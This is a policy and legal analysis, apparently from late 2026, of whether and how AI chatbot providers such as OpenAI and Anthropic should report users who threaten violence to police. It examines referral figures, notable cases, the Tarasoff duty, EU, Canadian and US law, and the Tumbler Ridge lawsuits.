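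Structured checklists help somewhat. A review by Fazel, Singh and colleagues (2012) in the British Medical Journal covered 73 samples and nearly 25,000 people. It found that 41% of those whom violence checklists rated as moderate or high risk went on to commit violence, while 91% of those rated low risk did not. The checklists were therefore much better at identifying safe people than dangerous ones. Violence was also common among the people studied, many of whom were prisoners or psychiatric patients, which made prediction easier than it would be for any AI provider. Among a billion ordinary users, nearly all of such a checklist's moderate- or high-risk ratings would be wrong.

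On this evidence, OpenAI's structured criteria and outside experts are good ideas, mainly because they should help reviewers dismiss harmless cases, but they can't make anyone good at predicting a particular massacre.

Research on school attackers supports the change in the criteria more directly. In 2002 the US Secret Service and the Department of Education published a study of 37 school attacks. In about four-fifths of them, someone else knew beforehand that the attacker was considering or planning an attack, but only 17% of the attackers had threatened their targets directly. A test that requires an explicit threat would therefore miss most of these attackers. The study covered only attackers, so it can't show how many other students talked in the same way and did nothing. A misuse team would need that number to know how often its referrals were wrong.

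### OpenAI's 200 referrals

OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals between July and September 2026, which is about two a day, or roughly one for every 4.5 million weekly users. The reviewers in the illustration made about a hundred times as many, so OpenAI is evidently selective, even under its looser test.

The low number of referrals does not show that they were accurate, because nobody knows how many users were planning attacks. If 1,000 users were planning attacks during those months, OpenAI could have referred at most about a fifth of them. If only ten were, nearly all of the referrals concerned people who would not have attacked anyone.

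OpenAI says that its referrals "are making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". Rijo found that it supported this claim with links to two news reports. One covered the Brazilian farmer accused of planning to kill his son. A court released him in August with an electronic bracelet and barred him from approaching the boy, so the authorities were still worried, but he had not been convicted. The other covered a cyberstalking case in Florida, which is not obviously a violent plot. OpenAI may have better examples that it can't publish, but two cases out of 200 are weak evidence about the rest.

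To judge the referrals, outsiders would need to know what the police found. OpenAI could report how many referrals led to a charge, how many led police to a weapon or a person who needed help, and how many were false alarms. It would have to ask the police for this information, and they may not answer. It already knows how many cases its reviewers considered and rejected, and how long it took from each flag to the call to police. It gave none of these figures and did not name the agencies that received the referrals.

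Providers can also count the attackers they missed, though this is harder. Each time the police name an attacker, a provider can search its records for accounts under that name, as OpenAI did after Tumbler Ridge. It could then count each year how many attackers had used its service, how many of them it had flagged, and how many it had referred to the police.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026. It will include anonymised examples and discuss how well the company's safeguards work. OpenAI has not committed itself to particular figures, so it could publish another total without the details that would make it useful. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, describes other changes that OpenAI announced at the same time:

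- ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone is fixating on violence or on seriously hurting another person, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times.
- ChatGPT will not reconstruct past mass attacks, for example by explaining how the attacker got the weapons.
- OpenAI is working on alerts to parents when it pauses a teenager's account for this reason. Since July, parents with linked accounts have received an alert if it closes the account over violence.

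These steps let OpenAI respond to worrying users without calling the police. A parent can also check a bedroom for a gun sooner than a misuse team can find the right police station. But a user whose chats keep ending may move to another service, where nobody has seen the earlier chats. A company that ends a chat because it is worrying should still have someone read it.

### Three referrals by Anthropic

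At least three referrals by Anthropic became public in the second half of 2026. Two of them concerned threats against Anthropic itself.

On a Friday afternoon in August, a user told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) summarises the police report, which the San Francisco Standard obtained. Anthropic banned the account and called the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* reports that the company told police the man meant to kill its employees, but did not give them transcripts of the chats. The man told the Standard that he had been joking. As of September 4, police had not arrested him.

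Anthropic called this its safeguards process "working as intended". If so, the process is slow, since nearly four days passed between the messages and the call. Leaving out the messages was also odd, because police who receive only a company's summary can't tell a joke from a plan and have to trust the judgement of the people who were threatened. A short extract with the surrounding replies would have better protected both the staff and the user.

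The Florida woman who said she used Claude like a diary wrote at 5:10 a.m. on Saturday, September 26, that she would shoot up the Lee County Sheriff's Office. Shortly after 1 a.m. the next night, she wrote that she had a new gun. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘You are never truly anonymous’* that deputies arrested her at home without incident and that prosecutors charged her on September 30. The court appointed a public defender and set her arraignment, the hearing at which a defendant answers the charge, for November 2.

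The referral is easy to defend because someone who has just threatened to attack a named building and then mentions a new gun is a strong candidate for an urgent police visit. The police could not have known whether she was writing a diary or planning an attack until they talked to her.

The felony charge is more doubtful. Florida's law covers written threats of a mass shooting sent in a way that lets another person see them. A message to Claude may fit, because Anthropic's staff can read it. But if the woman thought she was writing in a diary, she was not trying to frighten anyone. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors in a threats case must show that the speaker at least consciously disregarded the risk that others would see the words as a threat. That may be hard to prove if she believed no one would read her messages. In a case like this, Cheon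 and colleagues would let the provider warn the police but would want a separate justification for using the chat to punish the user.

In the third case, described in Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* (2026), a South Korean man in his forties threatened on November 24 to blow up Anthropic's headquarters. Anthropic sent his messages and account details to the FBI, which alerted the Korean police. They traced him through his IP address and went to his home on December 2, with a special unit on standby, but found no explosives. He told them that Claude's answers had annoyed him and that he had sworn at it as a joke.

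New Vision's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026) reports that police closed the case. Radar Digital, citing a Korean newspaper, reports that the authorities were still considering whether the man had committed a crime. Both could be true if the police had finished looking for a bomb but had not yet decided whether the messages were a crime.

Eight days passed between his threat and the visit, but a man in South Korea could have flown to California in one day. The delay suggests that someone along the chain did not consider the threat imminent, or that the chain was too slow to respond to an imminent threat.

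Three cases are too few to estimate how often Anthropic is wrong, and they are probably not typical, because a raid or an arrest is more likely to reach the news than a quiet conversation. All three users offered an innocent explanation, but a guilty person would presumably do the same, so what the police found at the door was better evidence than anything the users said afterwards.

The threats against Anthropic raise a further difficulty, because a company that may be the victim is not a neutral judge of whether a threat is credible. Its fear is reasonable. According to Brinsa, a few days after the August messages, guards stopped a man in its lobby who said that an executive would be killed. Eric Goldman, a law professor quoted by Common Dreams, expects AI companies to face pressure to "over-disclose" as they become more hated, although he sympathises with their fear of liability if they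 say nothing. When the provider is the target, a reviewer with no connection to its security staff should decide whether to call the police, and the police should see the actual words of the threat.

Anthropic's published figures on government requests list no emergency requests from police in the second half of 2025 and leave out the referrals the company made on its own, according to a Tom's Hardware report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026). OpenAI, which gave only a total, has therefore disclosed more about its referrals than Anthropic has.

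### Missing rules and a letter from prosecutors

Brinsa objects that Anthropic's policies describe what the company may do without explaining who decides, how fast, or by what test. He does not think Anthropic should have stayed silent about the August or September threats.

Susan Ariel Aaronson and Michael Moreno looked for such rules in what Anthropic, Baidu and Meta say publicly about violent content. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, published their paper, *AI Accomplices?*, on November 23, 2026. They gave the project a more openly critical title, *The Illusion of AI Responsibility and Violent Content*. Public documents are good evidence of what a company has promised its users but weaker evidence of what its staff do, because a misuse team may follow careful unpublished rules or ignore published ones.

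The three companies also differ in what misuse they can see and what they must report. Anthropic runs Claude on its own systems and can read the chats. Meta runs a chatbot too, but it has also released its Llama models for download. If someone plans an attack using a copy on a private computer, Meta cannot see the chats or refer the person to the police. Baidu, the Chinese company behind the chatbot Ernie, must report misuse to the authorities under Chinese rules from 2023. A single standard for referrals would therefore be too demanding for some providers and add little to what others must already do.

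On December 3, Prosecutors Against Gun Violence, a group of American state and local prosecutors, wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and several other companies. The 21 signers included the district attorneys of New York City's five boroughs and the chief prosecutors of Denver and Seattle. They complained that many AI platforms "continually neglect" to flag or end conversations with clear warning signs, or to alert the police.

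According to AsiaOne, they asked for five safeguards. Chatbots would refuse to explain how to modify guns illegally, build untraceable ones or avoid a background check. If a user showed interest in guns together with violent or suicidal intent, the chatbot would switch to a crisis protocol that the user could not undo by calling the conversation role-play. People would review high-risk conversations about guns and refer serious threats to the police or a mental health crisis team. Companies would publish their gun safety policies in one place and audit them for as long as the service ran.

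The crisis protocol would annoy some novelists, but losing a chatbot's help for an evening is much less harmful than a visit from armed police. The choice between police and a crisis team is also welcome, because two of the three cases that the prosecutors cited were suicides, for which a police officer is often the wrong person to send. But crisis teams do not exist everywhere, and a provider would need to know which places have one.

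The prosecutors also pointed out that OpenAI has no mandatory policy to alert police about users who indicate a plan to harm others. They are right, because OpenAI's statement that it notifies the police describes a practice, which it can change at will. But their own request doesn't define "serious", the hardest term in it. Everyone agrees that a company should refer a serious threat, and OpenAI's reviewers presumably thought they were applying such a test in June 2025. Prosecutors know what evidence persuades a judge to let police search a house or take a gun, so they could help most by telling companies which details a referral needs.

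## 1976 to 2026: legal duties to report threats of violence

OpenAI broke no Canadian law when it kept silent about the Tumbler Ridge account in 2025, and *Closing the Reporting Gap* concludes that it would have broken no American law either. Therapists in most American states have less freedom to stay silent about threats. The European Union requires some online companies to tell the police about threats to life. In 2026, British Columbia asked for a similar duty for AI companies, and Canada's federal government proposed a weaker measure.

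### The Tarasoff duty

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at a University of California clinic in Berkeley, told his therapist he intended to kill a woman the therapist could easily identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist asked the campus police to detain him. Officers questioned Poddar, thought he was rational, and let him go when he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her that October.

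Her parents sued. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the state's supreme court held that therapists must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim when they determine, or should have determined by the standards of their profession, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence. Reasonable care might mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking other steps. The court accepted that therapy depends on confidentiality, but wrote that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins".

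The same court limited the duty in *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980). A county had released a boy who had said he would kill a young child in his neighbourhood, and he did so within a day. The court found no duty to warn because he had not threatened an identifiable child. In 1985 the legislature narrowed the rule for therapists, who are now liable only if the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. Lior writes in *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?* that most states recognise some version of the duty. But the Texas Supreme Court refused to adopt the duty in 1999, so therapists there may tell the police about a threat but don't have to.

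Lior, a law professor, sees a case for extending this reasoning to AI companies, since they too may have special knowledge of a threat and a chance to act on it. Lior adds that therapists owe their patients stricter confidentiality than American AI companies owe their users, which should make a duty on the companies easier to justify. That comparison holds for confidentiality in general, but the Stored Communications Act makes it harder for a provider to carry out the Tarasoff duty to warn a threatened person. The Act's emergency exception covers only disclosures to government, so the provider could warn the person but not show them the messages.

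The requirement of an identifiable victim is also difficult to apply because, as Lior points out, violent language in chats often has no clear target. The user in the invented school case probably identified the victims well enough by naming a building, but someone who writes about shooting people in "a mall" has not.

The therapist in the Tarasoff case called the police about his patient, but the patient still killed Tatiana Tarasoff. The officers, who had authority that a therapist or a misuse team lacks, met the patient and misjudged the danger he posed.

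### What the duty changed

Therapists learned of the ruling quickly but often misunderstood it. Givelber, Bowers and Blitch (1984), in *Tarasoff, Myth and Reality*, surveyed therapists in several American cities and found that many thought it always required them to warn the victim, although the standard was flexible. Lawyers at AI companies would probably misread a duty of reasonable care as an order to call the police.

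It is much harder to tell whether the duty saved lives. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards compared states that adopted different rules at different times and estimated that mandatory duty-to-warn laws raised homicides by about 5%. Potentially violent people might avoid treatment if they expect the therapist to report them, and therapists might avoid taking them as patients.

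An effect of 5% is surprisingly large, because the rule can directly affect only killings by people who are in therapy or would be if the rule did not exist. States that imposed the duty may also have differed from other states in ways the study could not measure. The exact figure is not safe to rely on, but the result is a reason not to assume that a mandatory duty prevents more deaths than it causes.

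### Germany's reports to the federal police

In February 2022, section 3a of Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) took effect, requiring large social networks to report some of the posts they had removed after a complaint. If a post showed concrete signs of certain crimes, including threats to kill, the network had to send it to the Federal Criminal Police Office along with data such as the user's most recent IP address. The network had to tell the user about the report four weeks later unless the police asked it to wait. Officials expected about 250,000 reports a year.

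Google and Meta challenged section 3a in court, and in March 2022 the Cologne Administrative Court ruled in urgent proceedings that Germany temporarily could not enforce it against them. Both companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, and EU law generally leaves the supervision of an online service to its home country. Another member state can make exceptions for a particular service, but the court held that this did not permit a general rule for all large networks. The EU's Court of Justice took the same view of a similar Austrian law in November 2023, and Germany repealed most of its act in May 2024.

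The Cologne decision depended on which country may regulate a company, so it offers little guidance on whether a network may hand over a user's identity on suspicion alone. The four-week notice is still worth copying because it shows that a legislature can protect an investigation and also let a wrongly reported person find out about the report.

### Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act

An EU-wide duty, Article 18 of the Digital Services Act, avoids the German problem. It applies when a hosting service learns of information that raises a suspicion that a crime "involving a threat to the life or safety" of someone has happened, is happening or is likely to happen. The company must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities of the country concerned and give them all the relevant information it has. If it can't tell which country that is, it can inform the authorities where it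 is based, or Europol, the EU's police agency.

This duty applies to hosting services of any size, although *Closing the Reporting Gap* describes it as a duty on large online platforms. The maximum fine for breaking the Act's obligations is 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Another article of the Act rules out any general duty to monitor users.

Article 18 sets a lower threshold than OpenAI's because it requires a suspicion that a crime is likely, but doesn't require the danger to be imminent. The school case could easily meet this test without a date. A company must also send "all relevant information available", which could mean a long conversation, while German law had asked for a single post the user had published.

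Europe has no reliable public count of the reports companies make under Article 18, which has required them to report threats to life since 2024. The Act requires companies to publish figures on the orders they receive from authorities and the content they remove, but not on the warnings they send to the police.

The duty applies to chatbot providers only if they host information, which the Act defines as storing what a user provides, at the user's request. ChatGPT keeps a history of what people type, so OpenAI arguably hosts that text. The company could reply that it stores the text only to generate answers, and that the answers come from its model. The case for hosting seems stronger for saved chats, which users can reopen months later, than for temporary ones. If Article 18 applies, a provider that reports European users to the authorities only when violence is imminent is breaking the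 law.

### What Canada's Bill C-34 requires

Marc Miller, Canada's culture minister, introduced Bill C-34 on June 10, 2026, four months after the Tumbler Ridge attack. *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026) would create a Digital Safety Commission to regulate social media and chatbots. It would cover a chatbot only if people can use it to simulate a lasting human-like relationship and it has more users than a threshold that later regulations would set. The government could also designate smaller services that pose a significant risk. ChatGPT would presumably qualify, but the extortionist's coding model might not, and the bill addresses physical and psychological harm more than computer crime.

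Section 51 requires the chatbot to interrupt the conversation immediately if a user expresses an intention to do something that could kill or seriously injure a person. The chatbot must direct the user to a crisis service that suits the situation, is available at that moment and lets the user talk to a human. The same rule applies to suicide and self-harm.

A telephone helpline is an obvious choice for a suicidal user, but it's less clear which service would suit the user in the school case, and the bill doesn't name one. Section 51 also doesn't require anyone at the company to read the conversation after the interruption.

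The bill deals with the police separately, in section 17, which requires the Commission to issue guidelines on when a company "should notify" the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), what information it should send and how. The guidelines must cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. That wording requires only a suspicion of a risk and doesn't mention imminence. The Commission could set a stricter test within that wording, and it must take privacy and freedom of expression into account.

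Under section 58(1)(f), each chatbot company must tell the Commission which criteria and processes, "if any", it uses to decide whether to notify the police. A company with no criteria would therefore comply by telling the Commission that it has none. Under section 58(1)(g), each company must also report the number of notifications it made, the name of each agency it notified and the circumstances. As introduced, the bill creates no duty to notify the police about a threat.

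The public would get less information than the Commission. The published version of these plans must leave out the circumstances of each notification and anything else that could prejudice an investigation. Companies may also leave out trade secrets and confidential technical information, and some would probably try to use this exception to withhold their criteria. The public would still normally learn how many times a company had called the police and which forces it had called. OpenAI gave the number of referrals it made in the third quarter of 2026, but not which forces received them. The bill doesn't explicitly require companies to report how many referrals were false alarms.

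Other parts of the bill could matter more than they seem to:

- Section 12 says that companies need not search proactively for harmful content, although regulations may require them to block uploads of child abuse material.
- Section 52 requires companies to follow any future regulations on users who express an intention to kill or injure someone. This might be wide enough for a regulation that makes police referrals compulsory, though section 17 suggests that Parliament had guidelines in mind.
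- Social media companies must keep violent content they remove for a year so that evidence survives. The bill has no matching rule for chatbots.
- Employees can complain to the Commission about their company's compliance and ask it to keep their names confidential. About a dozen people at OpenAI reviewed the Tumbler Ridge posts, according to *Closing the Reporting Gap*, and a disagreement like theirs could reach a regulator this way.

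A company that ignored section 51 would face penalties, up to a maximum that depends partly on its worldwide revenue, but ignoring the guidelines on calling the police would not automatically break the law.

The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026) reports that British Columbia's attorney general objected to this gap. Her province had asked for a requirement to report violent content to the police, but Miller told her that the government preferred guidelines. In The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’ but safety advocates say more work* (2026), Wyatt Tessari L’Allié, the founder of a Canadian AI safety group, calls the bill an important first step whose effect depends on the details.

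### Where the Canadian bill stands

The House of Commons heritage committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings from the week of November 16 (Geist, 2026, *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*). Miller told reporters on December 1 that he was open to "reasonable" amendments (Karadeglija, 2026, *Government open to amending digital safety bill*). By December 5 the committee had one day of public testimony left and expected to turn to amendments in the new year. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) adds that the government has a majority and can vote down any change.

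The parties have mostly argued about other parts of the bill, especially a ban on social media accounts for children under 16 and the definition of hateful content. An amendment could still add a duty to notify the police.

The guidelines may also arrive late. Geist quotes Conservative MP Jacob Mantle, who told the House that, by the government's estimates, the new regulator might need 12 to 18 months or more before it could give guidance. If Parliament passed the bill in the spring of 2027, companies might wait until well into 2028 for guidance on when to call the police.

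### American bills in 2026

American legislators have written many chatbot bills, mostly about what the chatbot does to the user. *Common Chatbot Provisions* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) sorts the requirements in state and federal bills into six groups: transparency, age checks, content safety, licensed professions, data protection, and liability. It has no separate group for reporting users to the police.

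California's AB 1988 comes closest to Canada's section 51. The April 14 version required companion chatbots to pause after a user made two "credible crisis expressions" within 72 hours, and to direct the user to the 988 crisis line, according to the California State Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). An Assembly committee analysis listed harm to others among the problems that prompted the bill, though 988 is mainly a service for people who may harm themselves.

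As introduced, the bill would also have required companies to report these pauses to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year from 2028, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. Existing California law already requires companion chatbot companies to send that office yearly reports starting in July 2027. These reports must not identify users, according to a California Senate analysis, so the office can use them to learn how often crises occur but not to help a particular person.

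The GUARD Act, a bill in Congress, would impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots solicit minors to commit self-harm or violence. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on April 30, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), a release from the sponsor's office. The penalty would depend on what the chatbot says, so it would not apply if a user planned an attack without the chatbot's encouragement. The CHATBOT Act would require family accounts and parental consent for teenagers. The Senate Commerce Committee advanced it on August 5, and CCDH, a group that campaigns against online hate, lists it among the bills awaiting a vote in the full Senate.

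A House bill of June 25 would require reports about models. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a duty on developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities, any theft of a model's weights, and incidents that involve potential chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber threats to public safety. Some misuse by customers might qualify as such an incident, but the school case would not.

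These bills would probably reach more people than a duty to call the police, because far more users are in distress than are planning an attack. But the company would still decide whether to call the police in a case like Tumbler Ridge.

### Three designs for a duty

*Closing the Reporting Gap* proposes a reporting duty modelled on child-protection law. Providers would have to send a tipline the content that their software flags as a serious threat of harm, but they would not have to search for threats. The tipline would consult experts, who would decide whether to tell the police.

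The weak point is that a flag alone would trigger the duty. A flag means only that software has marked something as a possible threat, and in the earlier illustration the software produced about a million flags for some 21,000 referrals. A tipline that received every flag would have to do the reviewing that providers do now, without their knowledge of the account. Lior's version is more practical because the duty would begin only after people at the company had reviewed the flag, and it could be limited at first to the most serious and credible threats.

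The duty to report child abuse images is also a misleading model for reporting threats of violence in one respect. A child abuse image is itself illegal and a reviewer can usually recognise it, whereas a conversation about violence is usually legal and its importance depends on what the user does next.

*Between 988 and 911*, a report from New York University's Center on Tech Policy, proposes regulating providers' procedures. Providers would have to "maintain, disclose, and follow a violence escalation policy", according to the Social Science Research Council. They would have no general duty to monitor users, and the law would judge them on whether they had implemented the policy in good faith.

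A regulator can fairly easily check whether a company followed its own policy. If the policy promises that someone will read an urgent flag within an hour, the regulator can check the records to see whether someone did. The regulator doesn't have to decide whether the company should have predicted an attack, so the company has less reason to report weak cases to protect itself. But a company could publish a lax policy and follow it perfectly. The report's own test, which requires a threat to be credible, specific and imminent, might not have caught the Tumbler Ridge account in June 2025. Canada's section 58(1)(f) is a weaker version of this design, because it makes companies disclose their criteria without requiring them to have any.

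The last design is a clearinghouse staffed by professional threat assessors. Companies would send it worrying cases, and it would pass the serious ones to the police, much as Canada's FINTRAC does with reports from banks. Some advocates called this body a "digital safety commission". Canada's proposed Commission would have the same name, but under the bill it would issue guidelines and collect statistics, not assess individual users.

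A clearinghouse could be combined with either of the other designs. Its main advantage would be experience, since it would see the truly alarming cases from every company, each of which may see only a handful a day, and could learn from the police how those cases ended. It would need staff at all hours and a direct line for emergencies, because the extra step could delay a response until it was too late to stop an attack.

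### Diab's objections

In *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University in British Columbia, opposes both mandatory reporting and a clearinghouse. Diab begins by comparing what the authorities already knew about the shooter with what OpenAI had, which was only her chats. Police had answered several mental-health calls at her home, and hospitals had admitted her against her will more than once. Police had also seized guns from the household, but the lawful owner, who was not the shooter, petitioned to get them back.

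Doctors, banks and internet companies in Canada already have duties to report, but Diab thinks their task is different from an AI company's. They detect signs of a possible crime, while an AI company would have to interpret language and predict behaviour. Health professionals find this difficult even when they know a patient's history and access to weapons. A company that knows neither, and fears being penalized for not reporting, would report ambiguous cases and leave the police to assess them.

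This is a good argument against making companies decide who is dangerous, but a weaker one against making them pass on what they know, because a company that lacks context has reason to involve people who have it. In Tumbler Ridge, the police had that context.

The warning about too many reports is harder to answer. It would help to start the duty only after human review, and to penalize providers for ignoring flags rather than for each attacker they miss. But reviewers would still be tempted to refer doubtful cases, because their employers could be punished for not reporting.

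Diab concedes that a clearinghouse could reduce excessive reporting and make someone clearly accountable, but objects that it would still work from fragments of conversation and depend on companies scanning millions of private chats.

A clearinghouse with access to police and firearms records could bring these fragments together. In Tumbler Ridge, it could have found the calls and the seized guns within minutes. That would answer Diab's point about context, but a public body would then hold files that combine people's private thoughts with their police records, so strict deletion of cleared cases would be essential. OpenAI and its competitors already scan chats for their own reasons, so a clearinghouse wouldn't create the practice, though it would give governments an interest in seeing it continue.

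Diab prefers voluntary standards that companies develop with the police and mental health experts. In March 2026 Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, obtained promises of this kind from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI also agreed to reassess past cases under its new criteria. Diab wants similar agreements with other large providers.

Bill C-34 is closer to Diab's position than to British Columbia's, because its guidelines on calling the police would be advisory. Advisory guidelines work best on companies that already want to cooperate. A small provider with no misuse team could ignore them with few consequences, and an agreement with OpenAI does not cover users who switch to such a provider.

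### Carpenter and the privacy of chats

A mandatory duty to report raises a constitutional question that voluntary referral largely avoids, because the state would be ordering a company to hand over private conversations. In the United States, the most important case is *Carpenter*, the 2018 ruling on mobile phone location records. The FBI suspected Timothy Carpenter of a series of shop robberies and obtained 127 days of his location records, with about 100 locations a day. It used a court order under the Stored Communications Act, which required less evidence than a warrant.

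The Supreme Court ruled five to four that the FBI had needed a warrant. The Court had held in *United States v. Miller* that a bank customer had no right to privacy in records he shared with the bank, but the majority refused to extend that rule to data it described as "detailed, encyclopedic, and effortlessly compiled". It called its decision narrow and did not change the rule for ordinary business records.

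Chats reveal at least as much, and a federal appeals court had already held in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in emails their provider stores. If a company reported a defendant's chats to the police because the law required it, the defendant could cite both cases to argue that the state had taken the chats without a warrant. This argument is separate from the claim that a required scan makes the company an agent of the state.

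Prosecutors would reply that the Supreme Court upheld mandatory bank reports in 1974, and that companies report child abuse images under a similar law. Both comparisons are imperfect, because the bank reports contained only a few facts about a cash payment, and nobody has a legitimate privacy interest in an illegal image.

Their best answer would be the emergency exception, which lets police search without a warrant when they reasonably believe that someone is in immediate danger. *Carpenter* preserved that exception, so a duty limited to imminent threats would probably survive. A duty to report any serious suspicion would be much more vulnerable to challenge, but that is the kind of duty that would have covered the Tumbler Ridge account eight months before the attack.

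Legislators could reduce the risk by requiring a company to send only the threatening messages and the replies around them. The police would need a warrant for the rest, and a court would still scrutinize the messages the company had sent.

### The Canadian Charter

Canadian courts give more protection to information that people share with companies. In *R. v. Spencer* (2014), the Supreme Court of Canada held that police generally need legal authority to get the name linked to an internet address from a service provider. In *R. v. Bykovets* (2024), it extended privacy protection to the address itself. A Canadian chatbot user would therefore have a strong claim to privacy in the conversation, whoever stores it.

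Section 8 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms forbids unreasonable searches. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), the government's statement on the bill and the Charter, explains that a law authorising a search must intrude on privacy no more than reasonably necessary. Under section 7, a law that affects someone's liberty must not be overbroad, meaning it must not apply to conduct unrelated to its purpose. A duty to report every violent conversation would cover novelists writing violent scenes and would be hard to defend. A duty that required human review and concrete signs of danger would be easier to defend. Section 1 also allows reasonable limits on rights if the government can justify them.

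Guidelines are even safer from a Charter challenge, because the company decides whether to report and the Charter generally binds governments, not companies. That may be part of their appeal to Miller. Users are also less protected, since a person has a weaker constitutional claim when a company reports them voluntarily than when the law requires the report.

Canada's private-sector privacy law already lets companies disclose personal information in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. A company that uses this exception must inform the person the information is about, in writing and without delay. It can avoid giving notice by relying on another exception for information about a crime that someone has committed or is about to commit. Parliament could close that gap by requiring delayed notice in every case, as Germany did.

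### Does fear of a report keep people from seeking help?

Diab warns that people will stop discussing difficult emotions with chatbots if anything they type could lead to a police report, but gives no figures. Berlin, Malin and Dean (1991) provide related evidence from a clinic for sexual disorders at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore, where they studied what happened after Maryland required psychiatrists to report child sexual abuse that patients disclosed in treatment.

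Before the law changed, about seven abusers a year whom the authorities didn't know about came to the clinic voluntarily, and afterwards none did. Disclosures of new incidents by patients already in treatment also fell, from about 21 a year to zero. The law didn't help the authorities identify more abused children through the clinic. These are small numbers from one clinic, but a fall to zero is hard to dismiss as chance, and the law seems to have driven away the people it was meant to catch.

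A survey of American doctors by Dyrbye and colleagues (2017) suggests that the breadth of a rule affects people's willingness to seek help. About 40% said they would hesitate to seek treatment for a mental health condition because it might affect their medical licence. Doctors were more reluctant in states whose licence forms asked broadly about past illness than in states that asked only about current impairment. The survey measured stated intentions rather than behaviour, and fear for a licence may differ from fear of a police visit. Still, the result supports a narrow duty that people can understand.

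Chatbot users may react less strongly than the Baltimore patients. The patients knew that their psychiatrist had to report them, while many ChatGPT users evidently did not know in 2025 that OpenAI might. A law with a published policy would make the risk of being reported better known. That could frighten some people away, but it could also reassure the much larger number who are lonely, angry or suicidal and would never meet the test for reporting. For this reason, OpenAI's rule against referring adults who threaten only themselves is valuable, and a statute ought to preserve it.

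People who do become frightened can download a model and run it on their own computer, an alternative the patients lacked. No misuse team will read the conversation there, and nobody can enforce a crisis interruption.

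## 2026: lawsuits over missed warnings and the case for a liability shield

No statute required OpenAI to tell the police about the Tumbler Ridge account in 2025. Victims' families are now asking American judges to rule that ordinary negligence law imposes such a duty, and the widow of a man shot at Florida State University is making a related argument. If they win, providers will face lawsuits over dangerous users they chose not to report to the police, and will have good reason to ask legislators for a liability shield.

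### The Tumbler Ridge suits

Seven families filed suits against OpenAI in federal court in California on April 29, 2026, alleging that ChatGPT's design is inherently dangerous and that the company decided not to warn the police (Field, *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT Role In Canada School Shooting*, 2026). Thirty more plaintiffs had joined by early September, bringing the total to 37 claims (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

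The families accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooter. One suit, on behalf of a badly injured 12-year-old, alleges that OpenAI's software flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). The label is awkward for OpenAI because its reviewers decided against a referral on the grounds that they had not found credible and imminent planning. However, an automated label is weak evidence of what the user was doing.

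The plaintiffs in the September suits also allege that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, made the decision, and that the company put its reputation ahead of safety. Another executive, Jason Kwon, told Claims Journal (2026) that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved.

British Columbia sued in the same court on September 21. It alleges that Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders overruled safety staff who wanted to call the police, an account from whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. According to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), the province wants damages for costs such as a replacement school and mental health care. It also wants a court order to change how OpenAI handles chats that could lead to violence.

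OpenAI first argued that the cases belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) quotes the company's argument that local courts are "best suited" to questions of local law and policy. Moving the cases would probably also reduce what OpenAI would owe if it lost, because Canadian law caps damages for pain and suffering at around half a million Canadian dollars per person.

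OpenAI has also asked the judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, to dismiss the claims, arguing that it had no duty to call the police. The motion became public on December 7, though IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026) reports that OpenAI filed it weeks earlier. OpenAI denies having the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient threatens an identifiable person. It also says ChatGPT refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026).

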